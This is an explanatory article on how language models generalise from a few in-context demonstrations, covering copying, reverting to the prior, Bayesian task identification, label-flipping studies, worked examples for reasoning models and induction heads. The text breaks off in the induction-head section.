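# How far language models generalise from a handful of examples, and why their outputs stay close to the demonstrations

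## What does it mean to learn from a handful of examples, and to stay close to them?

A large language model is a computer program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a fragment of a word) that could come next. To write a sentence, the program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that the developer sets during pretraining. The developer runs the model over an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, and keeps adjusting the weights to give a higher probability to the token that actually came next. The Stanford AI Lab points out in a blog post about OpenAI's GPT-3 that the model can pick up a task from examples even though nothing in this procedure trains it to do so.

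A demonstration is an example that pairs an input with its desired output. *The broader spectrum of in-context learning* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2024) gives a small case in which a prompt pairs "hello" with "bonjour" and "thank you" with "merci", then breaks off after "goodbye". "Goodbye" is the test input, the new input on which the model must act, and a capable model continues with "au revoir". Researchers call this in-context learning. It doesn't change the model's weights, only its activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while it processes the prompt. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes an outer loop, pretraining, which changes the weights, and an inner loop, which runs inside a single prompt and changes only activations. The demonstrations therefore have no effect once they are removed from the prompt.

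The other way to use demonstrations is fine-tuning, in which the developer continues training the model on the chosen examples and so changes its weights. The change affects how the model responds to every later prompt, even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. *Comparing the Learning Dynamics of In-Context Learning and Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (Confavreux, Singh and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes the two methods by whether they change activations or weights. In both cases, the model starts with a prior from earlier training, which is what it would tend to do with the test input before any demonstration.

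In practice, a handful of demonstrations means anywhere from two to about a hundred. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) distinguishes zero-shot, one-shot and few-shot prompts, but does not define "few" precisely. Anthropic's prompting guide for its Claude models recommends three to five examples, varied enough that Claude does not pick up unintended patterns. Researchers often use 16. On the tasks in *Weight-Space Programming Writes In-Context Learning and Matches Fine-Tuning in Language Models* (2026), accuracy was 42.4% with one demonstration, 77.7% with four, 89.3% with 16 and 89.6% with 32. Many studies of "narrow" fine-tuning use thousands of examples, all on one subject or of one type, so their results are better evidence about the effect of variety than of number.

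### Distribution, support and coverage

Suppose a company wants a model to sort its customers' emails. Of these emails, 90% concern bills, 9% concern deliveries and 1% contain a legal threat. None is in Finnish. The mailbox, with these frequencies, is a distribution. If the company draws both its demonstrations and its test inputs from the mailbox, the test inputs are in-distribution. A test set in which half the emails contain legal threats is out-of-distribution because the frequencies differ, even though such emails also appear in the mailbox. A Finnish email is further from the distribution because it is outside the support, the set of inputs with a probability above zero under the distribution.

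Coverage, as distinct from support, is how much of the variety met in use appears among the examples. If 1% of the emails in this mailbox are legal threats, eight emails drawn at random will include none about 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power). Legal threats are then within the support but uncovered, as rare cases usually are when there are only a handful of demonstrations.

Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, a review of 449 papers on language processing, put the idea of a shift formally. They write a distribution over inputs x and outputs y as

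$$p(x, y) = p(x)\,p(y \mid x),$$

that is, how often an input occurs, times how probable an output is given that input. If only the first factor changes, as with the extra legal threats, the shift is a covariate shift. If the second changes, the same input now calls for a different output: the company reorganises, say, and billing complaints go to another department.

A language model's test input can also depart from two distributions, the pretraining text and the demonstrations. *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) tests these separately, with one shift between the training data and the prompt and another between the demonstrations and the test input. A test input can be common on the web yet unlike anything in the prompt. Tong, Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach*, define support for an instruction relative to a task. The word "revert" is common in programming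 text, where it means "undo", but in Indian English it means "reply". If pretraining never paired the word with the task of drafting a reply, it is outside the support for that task, however often it occurs elsewhere. Since nobody can list what a web-scale corpus contains, the boundary is hard to find in practice, and *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) calls it blurry. The term "out-of-distribution" therefore tells a reader little unless the writer specifies which distribution is meant and what differs.

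### Five kinds of novelty

A blog post by a former neural-network researcher, *Broadening the training set for alignment*, illustrates the trouble with a single line between "in" and "out". Imagine training a network to recognise forks with three tines and forks with five. A four-tined fork is new, but it sits between things the network has had in training. A six-tined fork is ordinary in every respect but one. A wooden fork with two tines, viewed from below through a transparent table, is new in several respects at once. All three are out-of-distribution, and nobody should expect one success rate for all of them. (This is an illustration and not an experiment, but later sections bear out the general point.)

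For language models it helps to separate five cases. Take four demonstrations that turn short singular nouns into plurals:

cat → cats, dog → dogs, cup → cups, pen → pens

The smallest departure from the examples is a new input of the same kind, such as "hat". For decades researchers tested little else, because they split their data at random into training and test sets. Hupkes and colleagues recount that models reached human-level scores on such splits but failed when the test data differed from the training data in genre, length or how familiar parts were combined.

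That last failure concerns new combinations of familiar parts, such as "dog pen". Both words occur in the demonstrations, but never together, and only "pen" should take the "s". A new format or length changes the shape of the input but not the operation, as with the list "hat, lamp, rug". Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, vary length and format separately from the task for this reason. In a new setting, the surroundings and subject matter change but the task stays the same, as when the noun is "stent" on a hospital's order form.

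An input may also call for a new task, such as turning "lamps" into the singular, which four pairs that all run from singular to plural do not demonstrate. Whether a task counts as new also depends on pretraining, and Lampinen and colleagues distinguish between learning a truly novel task in the prompt and recovering one that the model encountered in training. de Wynter (2025), in *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, concludes from a large-scale analysis that in-context learning generalises to unseen tasks only to a limited degree, and that its accuracy varies even between formally similar tasks. So the five cases are not evenly spaced steps, and a real input often belongs to more than one.

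### Copy, revert or apply

On an input that the demonstrations do not cover, a model can copy, revert to the prior, or apply the rule. Copying means reusing all or part of a demonstration's output where the test input calls for something else. Reverting to the prior means behaving as it would have without the demonstrations. Applying the rule means producing the output that the intended rule requires. To make reverting easy to recognise, suppose that this model would write a short definition if given only a noun and an arrow, with no demonstrations.

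| Kind of novelty | Test input | Copy | Revert to the prior | Apply the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New input of the same kind | hat | cats | a covering for the head | hats |
| New combination of familiar parts | dog pen | dogs pens | an enclosure for dogs | dog pens |
| New format or length | hat, lamp, rug | cats | three household objects | hats, lamps, rugs |
| New setting | stent (on a hospital order form) | pens | a tube that holds an artery open | stents |
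| New task | lamps (singular wanted) | lampss | devices that give light | lamp |

The model copies only part of an earlier output in "dogs pens" and "lampss". The "s" in "hats" also occurs in every demonstration, but it is not copied, because the test input requires it. Real outputs can also mix the responses. For example, a model that answers "hats" to the list of three has applied the rule to one noun and kept the one-word length of the demonstrations.

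Small older language models had difficulty with English plurals, which current models handle without trouble. *Mitigating Copy Bias in In-Context Learning through Neuron Pruning* (Ali, Wolf and Titov, 2024) tested GPT2-Small, BLOOM-560M and OPT-1.3B on three simple tasks, including turning singular nouns into plurals, and found that most of their errors were copies. The paper counts a wrong output as a copying error only if it is identical to one of the outputs in the prompt. If the prompt included "cats" as an output, answering "cats" for "hat" would count, but answering "dogs pens" would not, because it doesn't exactly match any single output in the prompt.

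Reverting is clearest when demonstrations contradict what a model has learned. If the prompt labels glowing film reviews "negative" and hostile ones "positive", some models still use the labels in their usual sense. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that this failure may come from interference by older associations.

A correct answer, on the other hand, often fails to show which of the three took place. Had the prompt said "give the singular of lamps", almost any model would have answered "lamp" with no demonstrations at all, and reverting and applying the rule would have coincided. The Stanford AI Lab post reports an experiment by Min and colleagues in which this seems to happen on a large scale. Across 12 models and 26 datasets, they replaced the correct outputs in the demonstrations with random ones from the same set of answers. Accuracy barely fell, and stayed well above that of prompts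 without demonstrations. Apparently the models took the format and the range of possible answers from the prompt, and the link between input and answer largely from pretraining. (The post reads this as Bayesian inference about which familiar task the prompt contains.)

Copying and rule-following can also produce the same output. *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models* (2024) compares the language model GPT-J with two models of word formation, one that applies rules and one that works by analogy to stored words. Both predict the same noun endings for made-up adjectives ending in "-able" or "-ish", so only GPT-J's answers on irregular classes of adjectives can distinguish between the two accounts.

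A model may produce "lamps" from memory because the word is common on the web. Made-up words at least rule out recall, so *Community size rather than grammatical complexity better predicts Large Language Model accuracy* (2025) tests models in Catalan, English, Greek and Spanish on the plurals of 30 invented nouns.

Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Copying to Composition*, use prompts with invented words in which copying a demonstration and applying the rule give different answers. One prompt defines "-or" as the ending for "big", "-um" for "one" and "-nak" for "many", gives "zud-or-um" as the word for one big zud, and asks for the word for many big wugs. Applying the definitions gives "wug-or-nak", while copying the ending of the closest demonstration gives "wug-or-um". Of 17 models, six gave the copied answer at least 70% of the two answers' combined probability, eight gave it at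 most 30%, and three fell in between. The models did not divide by size. The 12-billion-parameter Pythia copied, while a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters favoured the rule.

### Measuring closeness

The simplest measure of closeness is overlap. *Reservoir Computing as a Language Model* (2025) gives a common form of it. Let $G_n$ be the set of distinct runs of n words (or other units) in the generated text, and $R_n$ the same for a reference text. Then

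$$\text{Overlap}_n = \frac{|G_n \cap R_n|}{|G_n|}.$$

If we compare single words against the four plural outputs, "dogs pens" scores 1 and the correct "dog pens" scores 0.5. Even the correct answer overlaps with those outputs, because the task requires it, so a high score is evidence of copying only to the extent that it exceeds the score of a correct answer.

How close an output appears also depends on which texts it is compared with and what kind of similarity is counted. An average over many texts can hide one near-duplicate, so *TinyStories* (2023) compares each generated story with the single closest story in the training data. Word overlap also misses content that has been borrowed but reworded. *CopyBench* (2024), which tests whether models reproduce copyrighted books, counts shared events and characters as well as shared strings of words. By such a measure, a new story that reused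 a demonstration's plot would count as close to it even if the two had hardly a phrase in common.

Agreement of format concerns the shape of an output, such as its length, layout and whether it opens with a greeting. It can be high even when no words overlap. For example, "hats" shares no word with the four demonstrations, but like them it is a single lower-case plural. Length is easy to count and has its own literature, including *In-Context Learning (and Unlearning) of Length Biases* (2025), which treats length as a statistical regularity that a model can learn from its demonstrations whether or not the prompt's writer intended it.

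Overlap and format don't show whether an output is right, so researchers plot accuracy against the similarity between test input and examples. The scoring rule affects what such a plot can show. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from scratch on two operations on strings of letters, one that replaces each letter with the letter 13 places along in the alphabet and one that moves every letter one position to the left. The share of entirely correct outputs, working included, was 100% for pairs of operations from the training data, 0.01% for a new pairing of familiar operations, and zero when one or both operations were new. By this measure, performance falls almost to zero as soon as the pairing is unfamiliar. Edit distance, a scaled count of the character changes needed to reach the correct text, rises more gradually. It was 0.13 for the new pairing, 0.17 with one new operation and 0.30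 with two, so errors grew as the task became less like the training data.

In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) could measure the distance between tasks unusually precisely because each task was a linear function defined by a direction in ten-dimensional space. The smaller the angle between two directions, the more similar the tasks. They trained models on tasks within a set angle of one fixed direction, then measured error in five-degree bands at increasing angles from it. When the training range was narrow, error stayed low up to the edge of the range and grew beyond it. They note that a model can fail beyond the range by using the closest task inside it, which amounts to copying a whole task.

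Text has no single obvious measure of how far a new input is from the demonstrations. If the demonstrations include "cat" and "cup", "cat" is closer to "hat" in spelling, but "cup" is probably closer in meaning because it is also a household object. An experimenter has to choose a measure before plotting accuracy against distance, and a model's accuracy may fall steeply with one measure and hardly at all with another.

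## What can a model infer from a few examples?

The four demonstrations cat → cats, dog → dogs, cup → cups and pen → pens fit at least three rules: add "s" to any input, give the English plural, or add "s" to three-letter nouns and leave longer ones alone. The rules differ on "bus", where the English plural is "buses" but the other two rules give "buss", and on "lamp", which only the third leaves unchanged. Adding "hat → hats" and "rug → rugs" to the prompt wouldn't rule out any of them, because all three give those outputs too.

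Statisticians and philosophers call this underdetermination, meaning that the data fit several rules that give different answers on new cases. It affects any learner, however capable. A model that answers "lamps" must therefore be relying on something besides the four outputs.

### Choosing among familiar tasks

A model may already know many tasks from pretraining and use the demonstrations to identify which one to perform. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) develops this idea mathematically. It assumes that each pretraining document has an underlying "concept" that shapes its text. An encyclopedia biography, for instance, gives a name, then a nationality, then an occupation. Inferring the concept from the text so far helps a model predict the next word, and the model can use the same ability on a prompt. After "Albert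 Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 gives "Polish" the highest probability as the continuation of "Marie Curie was".

Bayesian inference is a method for weighing hypotheses. It starts with a probability for each one, multiplies that by how probable the hypothesis makes the evidence, and rescales the results to add up to one. In a simplified form that treats the demonstrations as independent of one another once the task is fixed, the calculation is

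$$p(\theta \mid D, x) = \frac{1}{Z}\; p(\theta)\; p(x \mid \theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n} p(x_i, y_i \mid \theta).$$

Here θ is a task (Xie and colleagues' "concept"), D is the set of n demonstrations, $x_i$ and $y_i$ are the input and output of demonstration number i, and x is the test input. The term $p(\theta)$ is the prior probability of the task, roughly how common it was in pretraining. Each $p(x_i, y_i \mid \theta)$ is a likelihood, the probability that the task would produce that particular pair, and $p(x \mid \theta)$ is the probability that it would produce the test input. Z is whatever number makes the results add up to one. The left-hand side is the posterior, the probability of the task given the whole prompt. The prediction is then an average over tasks, weighted by the posterior:

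$$p(y \mid x, D) = \sum_{\theta} p(y \mid x, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D, x).$$

A model need not store a list of tasks or compute this sum explicitly. If concepts do generate the documents, the sum gives the best possible prediction, so any model that predicts the next token perfectly would match it. Xie and colleagues assume that the model's predictions are perfect in this sense.

A prompt, however, looks unlike a pretraining document. Biographies do not go from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so the joins between demonstrations are improbable text under every concept. Xie and colleagues prove that the right task still wins if each demonstration carries more evidence than the joins add noise. They compare a wrong task θ with the right one, θ*, through the average

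$$r_n(\theta) = \frac{1}{n} \log \frac{p(D, x \mid \theta)}{p(D, x \mid \theta^*)}.$$

The evidence for the wrong task, relative to the right one, is $\exp(n \cdot r_n(\theta))$. If $r_n$ settles at −0.7, this ratio roughly halves with each new demonstration and is below one in a thousand after ten. To test the theory, the researchers built a small artificial language with the structure it assumes and trained two types of neural network on it, transformers (the type behind today's language models) and the older LSTMs. Both learned in context, and accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations. In some settings the networks did better with no demonstrations than with one or a few, a pattern also seen in GPT-3.

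The proof covers the limit as the number of demonstrations goes to infinity, which makes it a poor fit for explaining learning from a handful. *The Learnability of In-Context Learning* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2023) gives guarantees for a finite number of demonstrations, for a much wider class of pretraining mixtures and for models that fit the pretraining data imperfectly. In this result, the evidence for a wrong task shrinks exponentially, both with the number of demonstrations and with how different the right task is from its closest rival. The result assumes a minimum prior probability for every task, because a sufficiently rare task would be nearly impossible to recognise. Wies, Levine and Shashua conclude that in-context learning is more about identifying a task than learning one.

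Even an ideal predictor makes mistakes while the task is uncertain. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) splits the expected error into a "Bayes gap", the distance between the actual model and the ideal predictor, and a "posterior variance", which is the same for every model and shrinks as the context grows. Better pretraining can reduce only the Bayes gap, so it cannot settle which plural rule the writer of those four pairs intended.

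### Why a few examples favour a narrow reading

When two rules give the same outputs on every demonstration, it may seem that the demonstrations cannot favour either. But the likelihood of a demonstration has two factors:

$$p(x_i, y_i \mid \theta) = p(x_i \mid \theta)\; p(y_i \mid x_i, \theta).$$

The rules agree on the outputs, so the last factor is the same for both, but the factor for the input can differ. A rule that covers fewer inputs divides its probability among fewer cases, so each case gets more. Psychologists who study concept learning call this the size principle. If a rule covers |h| equally likely cases and the n examples are random draws from them, the examples have a likelihood of $(1/|h|)^n$. The ratio of the smaller set's likelihood to the larger set's therefore grows exponentially with n.

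Suppose that a company shows a model how to answer five customer emails. Under a narrow rule, the style of reply applies only to billing complaints, of which there are 10 equally likely kinds. Under a broad rule it applies to all 100 kinds of email, including those 10. Before any demonstrations, the broad rule is far more plausible, at odds of 99 to 1. All five demonstrations then turn out to be billing complaints. The likelihood ratio is

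$$\frac{(1/10)^5}{(1/100)^5} = 10^5 = 100{,}000,$$

and the posterior odds for the narrow rule are 100,000 / 99, or about 1,010 to 1. Most of the reversal happens early. One demonstration reduces the odds for the broad rule from 99 to 1 to about 10 to 1, a second makes them almost exactly even, and a third puts the narrow rule ahead by about 10 to 1. The probability that the next email the rule covers will be about something other than billing falls from 89% with no demonstrations to less than 0.1% after five.

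If the rule covered all 100 kinds, five random draws would all land in a given tenth only once in 100,000 times, so coincidence is an unlikely explanation. But a single demonstration about a late delivery would overturn this inference, because the narrow rule would then have a likelihood of zero.

This conclusion depends on the examples being random draws from the cases that the rule covers. Suppose instead that an employee copied the top five emails from the billing department's inbox. The inputs would then have been billing complaints whichever rule was right, so $p(x_i \mid \theta)$ is the same under both rules and cancels. The likelihood ratio is 1, and the odds stay at 99 to 1 for the broad rule. So if two learners see the same demonstrations and differ only in what they assume about how the examples were chosen, one should be almost certain of the narrow rule and the other almost certain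 of the broad one.

People seem to follow the size principle, though imperfectly. *Evidence for the size principle in semantic and perceptual domains* (Peterson and Griffiths, 2017) found support for it across a varied collection of datasets. In *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction* (Fernbach, 2006), participants who were explicitly told that the examples were random draws from the category followed the principle more often than those who were not, but still not consistently.

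There is reason to expect language models to make the random-draw assumption, or something close to it. Pretraining trains the model to predict every token of a document, including the parts that would serve as inputs in a prompt, and in ordinary documents the subject matter and the task are related. Xie and colleagues assume this relationship by having each concept generate its own inputs. A model that makes the random-draw assumption would treat five billing emails as evidence about the task even if the prompt's writer had picked them for convenience. This is an inference from how pretraining works, not a measurement, but it would explain why outputs stay close to the demonstrations in ways nobody intended.

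The test input is also evidence about the task, through the term $p(x \mid \theta)$, which the email example leaves out. If delivery emails were impossible under the narrow rule, a delivery email as the test input would refute that rule, whatever the five demonstrations had suggested. Text seldom rules anything out so completely, and Wies and colleagues assume that every token has some minimum probability under every concept. If the delivery email has a probability of 1 in 10,000 under the narrow rule and 1 in 100 under the broad rule, the odds for the narrow rule drop by a factor of 100, from about 1,010 to 1 to about 10 to 1. The narrow rule is still the more probable one, but it offers hardly any guidance on the test input, so copying and reverting to the prior both seem plausible.

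### How fast demonstrations identify a task, and which tasks they cannot reach

The most detailed recent treatment is the October 2026 paper by Tong and colleagues, which asks what happens when an instruction or a task lies outside the support of the pretraining data. For a task inside it, they prove that once there are enough demonstrations,

$$\left| M(y \mid z) - p(y \mid x, t^*) \right| \le \beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M.$$

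M(y | z) is the probability that the model gives to output y after prompt z, and p(y | x, t*) is the probability it should give if it knew the right task t*. N is the number of demonstrations. The rate α measures how strongly each demonstration separates the right task from the rival task hardest to tell apart from it. β includes everything that does not grow with N, such as the task's prior probability and the wording of a shared instruction. The last term, $\varepsilon_M$, is the model's departure from ideal inference, which more demonstrations do not remove.

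Because α is in the exponent, the choice of demonstrations can matter more than their number. With β at 1, eight demonstrations reduce the first term to 0.02 if α is 0.5, but only to 0.67 if α is 0.05. Tong and colleagues illustrate a low rate with the prompt "Japan → Tokyo, France → Paris, USA → ?". Tokyo and Paris are both capitals and largest cities, so the pairs fit either Washington or New York as the answer. The pairs "Australia → Sydney, Turkey → Istanbul" rule out capitals at once, because neither city is a capital.

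Another test used a task that matches countries with sports. In one pool of demonstrations, the sport was a distinctive national or traditional one, which identified the rule. In the other, several rules could explain the pairing. With eight demonstrations, a Qwen3 model with 30 billion parameters scored 16.4% with the ambiguous pool and 55.9% with the clearer one. A Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters scored 20.2% and 60.2%. Clearer examples therefore raised the score far more than a roughly eightfold increase in model size did.

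Misleading instructions work similarly. An odd instruction repeated with every demonstration adds a fixed handicap that enough evidence can outweigh, but if each demonstration has a different odd instruction, the handicaps can accumulate along with the evidence. Tong and colleagues gave the 235-billion-parameter model three-digit additions with the wrong operator symbol, using up to 50 demonstrations. When the symbol was always ×, the model's probabilities for the correct digits became steadier as demonstrations were added. When the symbol changed between demonstrations, the probabilities still made large jumps even after many demonstrations.

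A task with a prior probability of zero is a different matter. The posterior is the prior times the likelihoods, and zero times anything is zero, so an ideal Bayesian learner would never select such a task, even after a million demonstrations. The best it could do is mix the predictions of tasks it knows. Tong and colleagues describe a way round this. If the unfamiliar task breaks down into K steps that are each familiar, the model only ever has to identify the step it is on. The total error is then at most

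$$E_1 + E_2 + \dots + E_K,$$

where each $E_k$ is the earlier bound, $\beta e^{-\alpha N} + \varepsilon_M$, with the values that belong to step k. Ten steps with an error of 1% each give a limit of 10%, and one badly identified step can spoil the whole chain.

In a small demonstration, researchers fine-tuned a three-billion-parameter Llama model to add six-digit numbers and used seven-digit addition as the unfamiliar task. One plan used only operations the model had practised: add the first six digits, multiply by ten, add the last digits, and combine the results. Another plan required seven-digit additions along the way, and the model did worse with it than when asked for the answer directly. The researchers wrote the plans themselves, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model could find such a plan unaided.

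It is hard to say which tasks have a prior of zero. The Stanford AI Lab post discusses a made-up task in which the right label for a sport is "animal" and the right label for a vegetable is "sport". GPT-3 learned it almost perfectly from examples, although such labelling cannot have been common on the web. The post suggests that a concept may be a combination of parts, and that swapping labels is a general operation that appears in pretraining even if this particular swap does not. That is reasonable, but it makes the account harder to refute. If any success on a strange task shows that its parts were familiar, only failures can be evidence that a task had a prior of zero, and failures can also have other causes.

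### Do models actually update this way?

Real models approximate the theoretical ideal unevenly. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* (Gupta, Corona and colleagues, 2025) tested models on sequences of flips from biased coins. The models' initial predictions were often skewed, but they updated broadly as Bayes' rule requires, and the remaining errors came mainly from the poor starting point. On a wider range of problems, *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) found that models generally violate Bayes' rule when they update in context. Coin flips are probably the easiest case, because they involve only one unknown number and one kind of evidence.

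*An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (Lepori, Johnston and colleagues, 2026) makes a more basic objection. Bayesian accounts explain how to choose from a set of candidate rules, but they typically leave the researcher to supply the set. In the email example, the problem statement limited the choice to billing complaints or all emails, but Bayes' rule itself does not exclude a candidate such as "emails with an even number of words".

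Lepori and colleagues propose a mechanism that needs no such list. The model averages the internal representations of the examples, then stretches the average along the features that usually matter when words have something in common, such as being a bird, rather than features like having a vowel as the second letter. They gave lists of four words from a category to five models with one to seven billion parameters, and measured how the earlier words changed the representation of the last one. On new lists, a single fixed transformation predicted this change with more than 80% of the attainable score at most layers, and a more flexible method that could adapt to each list did no better. The fixed transformation also helped predict the change for categories not used to fit it. However, the categories were mostly familiar, and the researchers caution that the result may not carry over to ones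 invented on the spot.

The attainable score was itself low, at most about 0.6 out of 1, because reordering the same four words changed the representation substantially. This is hard to reconcile with the simple Bayesian formula, which multiplies the likelihoods together, so their order makes no difference.

### A rule, or only a format?

If demonstrations only help a model find a task it already knows, they may not need to be correct. The best-known evidence is the random-label experiment described earlier, from *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022). It tested six language models, the largest of which was GPT-3, and scored each in two ways, which is how the paper counts "12 models". With 16 demonstrations, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points, averaging 2.6 on classification tasks and 1.7 on multiple-choice questions.

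Other changes lowered accuracy more. When Min and colleagues kept the labels but replaced the input texts with random sentences from a news corpus, accuracy fell by 3 to 16 points in most set-ups. Using random English words as labels lowered it by 5 to 16 points when the models had to generate the label. Accuracy hardly improved beyond eight demonstrations. The kind of input, the set of possible answers and the layout all affected accuracy, and a few examples were enough to convey them.

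Both theories of task identification are consistent with this. The Stanford post argues that the link between input and output is only one of several sources of evidence about the task, so a prompt with random labels still contains the others. Wies and colleagues prove that their guarantee still holds with randomly flipped labels. On this reading, "examples only convey format" is too strong even for the 2022 results, since the inputs also helped the models identify the task.

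Random labels, though, follow no rule that the model could learn instead. *Larger Language Models Do In-Context Learning Differently* (Wei et al., 2023) reversed every label, which gives the model a consistent rule that contradicts the labels' usual meaning. It used 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the original labels, so a model that followed the reversal perfectly would score 0%. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with reversed ones, so it followed the new rule on more than three quarters of the test inputs. Small models barely changed their answers. The accuracy of the original GPT-3 models fell to the level of guessing but not below it.

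The same researchers replaced "positive" and "negative" with "foo" and "bar", so the models could learn what the labels meant only from the demonstrations. Large models lost little accuracy, while small ones lost a lot. When the task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another, Google's PaLM was near chance with 8 billion and 62 billion parameters but well above it with 540 billion. Instruction tuning, which is fine-tuning on many tasks phrased as instructions, made PaLM better at learning "foo" and "bar" but worse at following reversed labels. When all the labels were reversed, accuracy measured against the correct labels fell as low as 31% for models without instruction tuning, but never clearly below chance for the tuned ones.

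Model size does not fully explain whether a model can learn reversed labels from examples. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models cannot adopt reversed labels, and attributes this to the meanings that words such as "positive" acquire in pretraining. Yet in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025), every model, including two with about 1.2 and 1.3 billion parameters, gained from reversed demonstrations on tasks that depend on understanding the context. Part of the difference may be that a model can gain from reversed demonstrations without completely overriding the usual meanings of the labels. In Bayesian terms, a strong prior for the usual meaning takes more evidence to overturn, and models seem to differ in how much weight they give that evidence.

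### Worked examples and reasoning models

For several years, the standard way to get a model to solve mathematical problems was to show it a few worked examples with every step written out. Developers now train many models to write out their working unprompted. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 examine what worked examples still add.

Cheng, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, found that part of the apparent benefit of examples came from scoring errors. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, common evaluation software takes the last number in the output as the answer. Models without examples often put their answer inside a LaTeX "boxed" command, which the software could misread. Once the researchers corrected this, prompts without examples scored highest. They then tried seven ways of selecting eight examples, on GSM8K and the harder MATH dataset,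 and strong models mostly did as well or better without examples. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference to Qwen2.5-72B. Weaker and older models, such as LLaMA2-7B, gained from proper examples, presumably because they could not produce the reasoning steps themselves.

The clearest separation of format from accuracy is in Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*. They scored the same GSM8K outputs in two ways. A strict rule accepted an answer only after the marker "####", which the dataset's own solutions use. A lenient method asked the model afterwards to state its final answer as a number. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with examples from the dataset and no instruction about format, the results were:

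| Demonstrations | Correct under the strict rule | Correct under the lenient method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 86.9% |
| 2 | 14.7% | 85.8% |
| 4 | 52.8% | 87.6% |
| 8 | 72.9% | 86.4% |
| 16 | 81.1% | 84.5% |

The lenient scores show that the model could already do the mathematics and was learning to use the marker from the examples, although under the strict rule it appears to learn the mathematics itself. With no examples, it scored 88.6%, higher than any figure in the table.

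Mathstral, a model specialised in mathematics, lost more, falling from 83.8% with no examples to at most 74.2% with examples from the dataset. It scored 83.6% when the examples were solutions it had written itself, so the harm came from the style of the human solutions, not from having examples in the prompt. The general-purpose Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved from 67.3% without examples to as much as 80.3% with them. But adding "Let's think step by step" to a prompt without examples raised its score to 81.4%, which suggests that the examples had helped mainly by getting it to show its working.

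Examples can lower a strong model's accuracy even when they are written by a strong reasoning model instead of taken from human-written school solutions. Wang, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *From Harm to Help*, tested five models with solutions by DeepSeek-R1, retrieving the most similar solved problems for each test question. Accuracy fell for all five. On AIME 2025, a difficult mathematics competition, it fell by roughly 6 to 16 points with one example and by up to 35 with three. On GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, it fell by 1 to 5 points with one example and by 4 to 8 with three. Two of the models had learned from R1's solutions in training, so the style was familiar to them.

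The similarity between the examples and the test questions seems to have caused the problem. In one case, both involved the digits 1 to 8. The example was about making two four-digit numbers as close as possible, and its solution split the digits into two groups with sums of around 18. The test question was about divisibility by 22, but the model reused the two sums of 18 in its solution. Wang and colleagues got some benefit from the examples by having the model first compare the two problems and extract a strategy, then solve the new problem with the example removed. This raised GPT-4.1's score on AIME 2025 from 34.0% without examples to 48.0%, so the examples contained useful information that the model failed to extract when it simply read them before answering.

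The format of examples can also affect accuracy. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (November 2026), a report on a Russian base model (a model that has had only pretraining), states that longer worked examples generally raised scores on MATH-500, a sample of the MATH problems. Solution length is part of the format, and a model that copies short solutions has less space to reason. The developers left out the examples on harder problems because they could limit how long the model reasoned. Two other base models, GLM-4.5-Air and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, did substantially worse without examples.

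All of these are tests of mathematics and science, where the question makes the task clear, so a capable model has little left to infer from examples except how to present the answer. It has more to infer when the rule appears only in the prompt. Matsutani, Kojima and colleagues (2026), in *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs*, placed the names of fruits on a hidden grid and gave models a list of the fruits visited on a random walk, so that neighbours on the list were neighbours on the grid. A few pairs of fruits illustrated a move of two steps to the right, and the model had to make the same move from a new fruit. Models do badly at this without further help. Each demonstration was a complete solved case with the fruits in different places, so copying its answers would not work.

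Three Qwen3 models became more accurate on five shapes of grid as demonstrations were added, up to 32, and demonstrations helped nine models from seven families. They helped even when their grid had a different shape from the test grid. The layout of the test grid could be recovered from the models' activations just as well without demonstrations as with 32, so the models had already worked out the layout, and the demonstrations led them to use it. Similar demonstrations also improved results on the abstract puzzles of ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on the board game Othello and on tasks that involve using websites.

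## How does a model come to copy the nearest example?

Bayes' rule describes which answer a model should favour after a set of demonstrations, but not how a network computes that answer. In a transformer, attention, the operation that moves information between tokens, does much of this computation. The network keeps a vector (a list of numbers) for every token, and each layer revises these vectors. Within a layer, components called attention heads add information from earlier tokens' vectors to later ones.

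### Induction heads

The best-understood copying mechanism is the induction head, which Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied in 34 transformers. Take the text "The cat sat on the mat. The cat". Two heads in different layers work together to continue it with "sat":

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each token's vector some information about the token just before it. The vector for "sat" now also records that "cat" came before it.
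2. In a later layer, the induction head compares the latest token, the second "cat", with these records. The best match is at "sat", so that position gets most of the head's attention.
3. The head copies the token it finds there, which raises the probability of "sat" as the next token.

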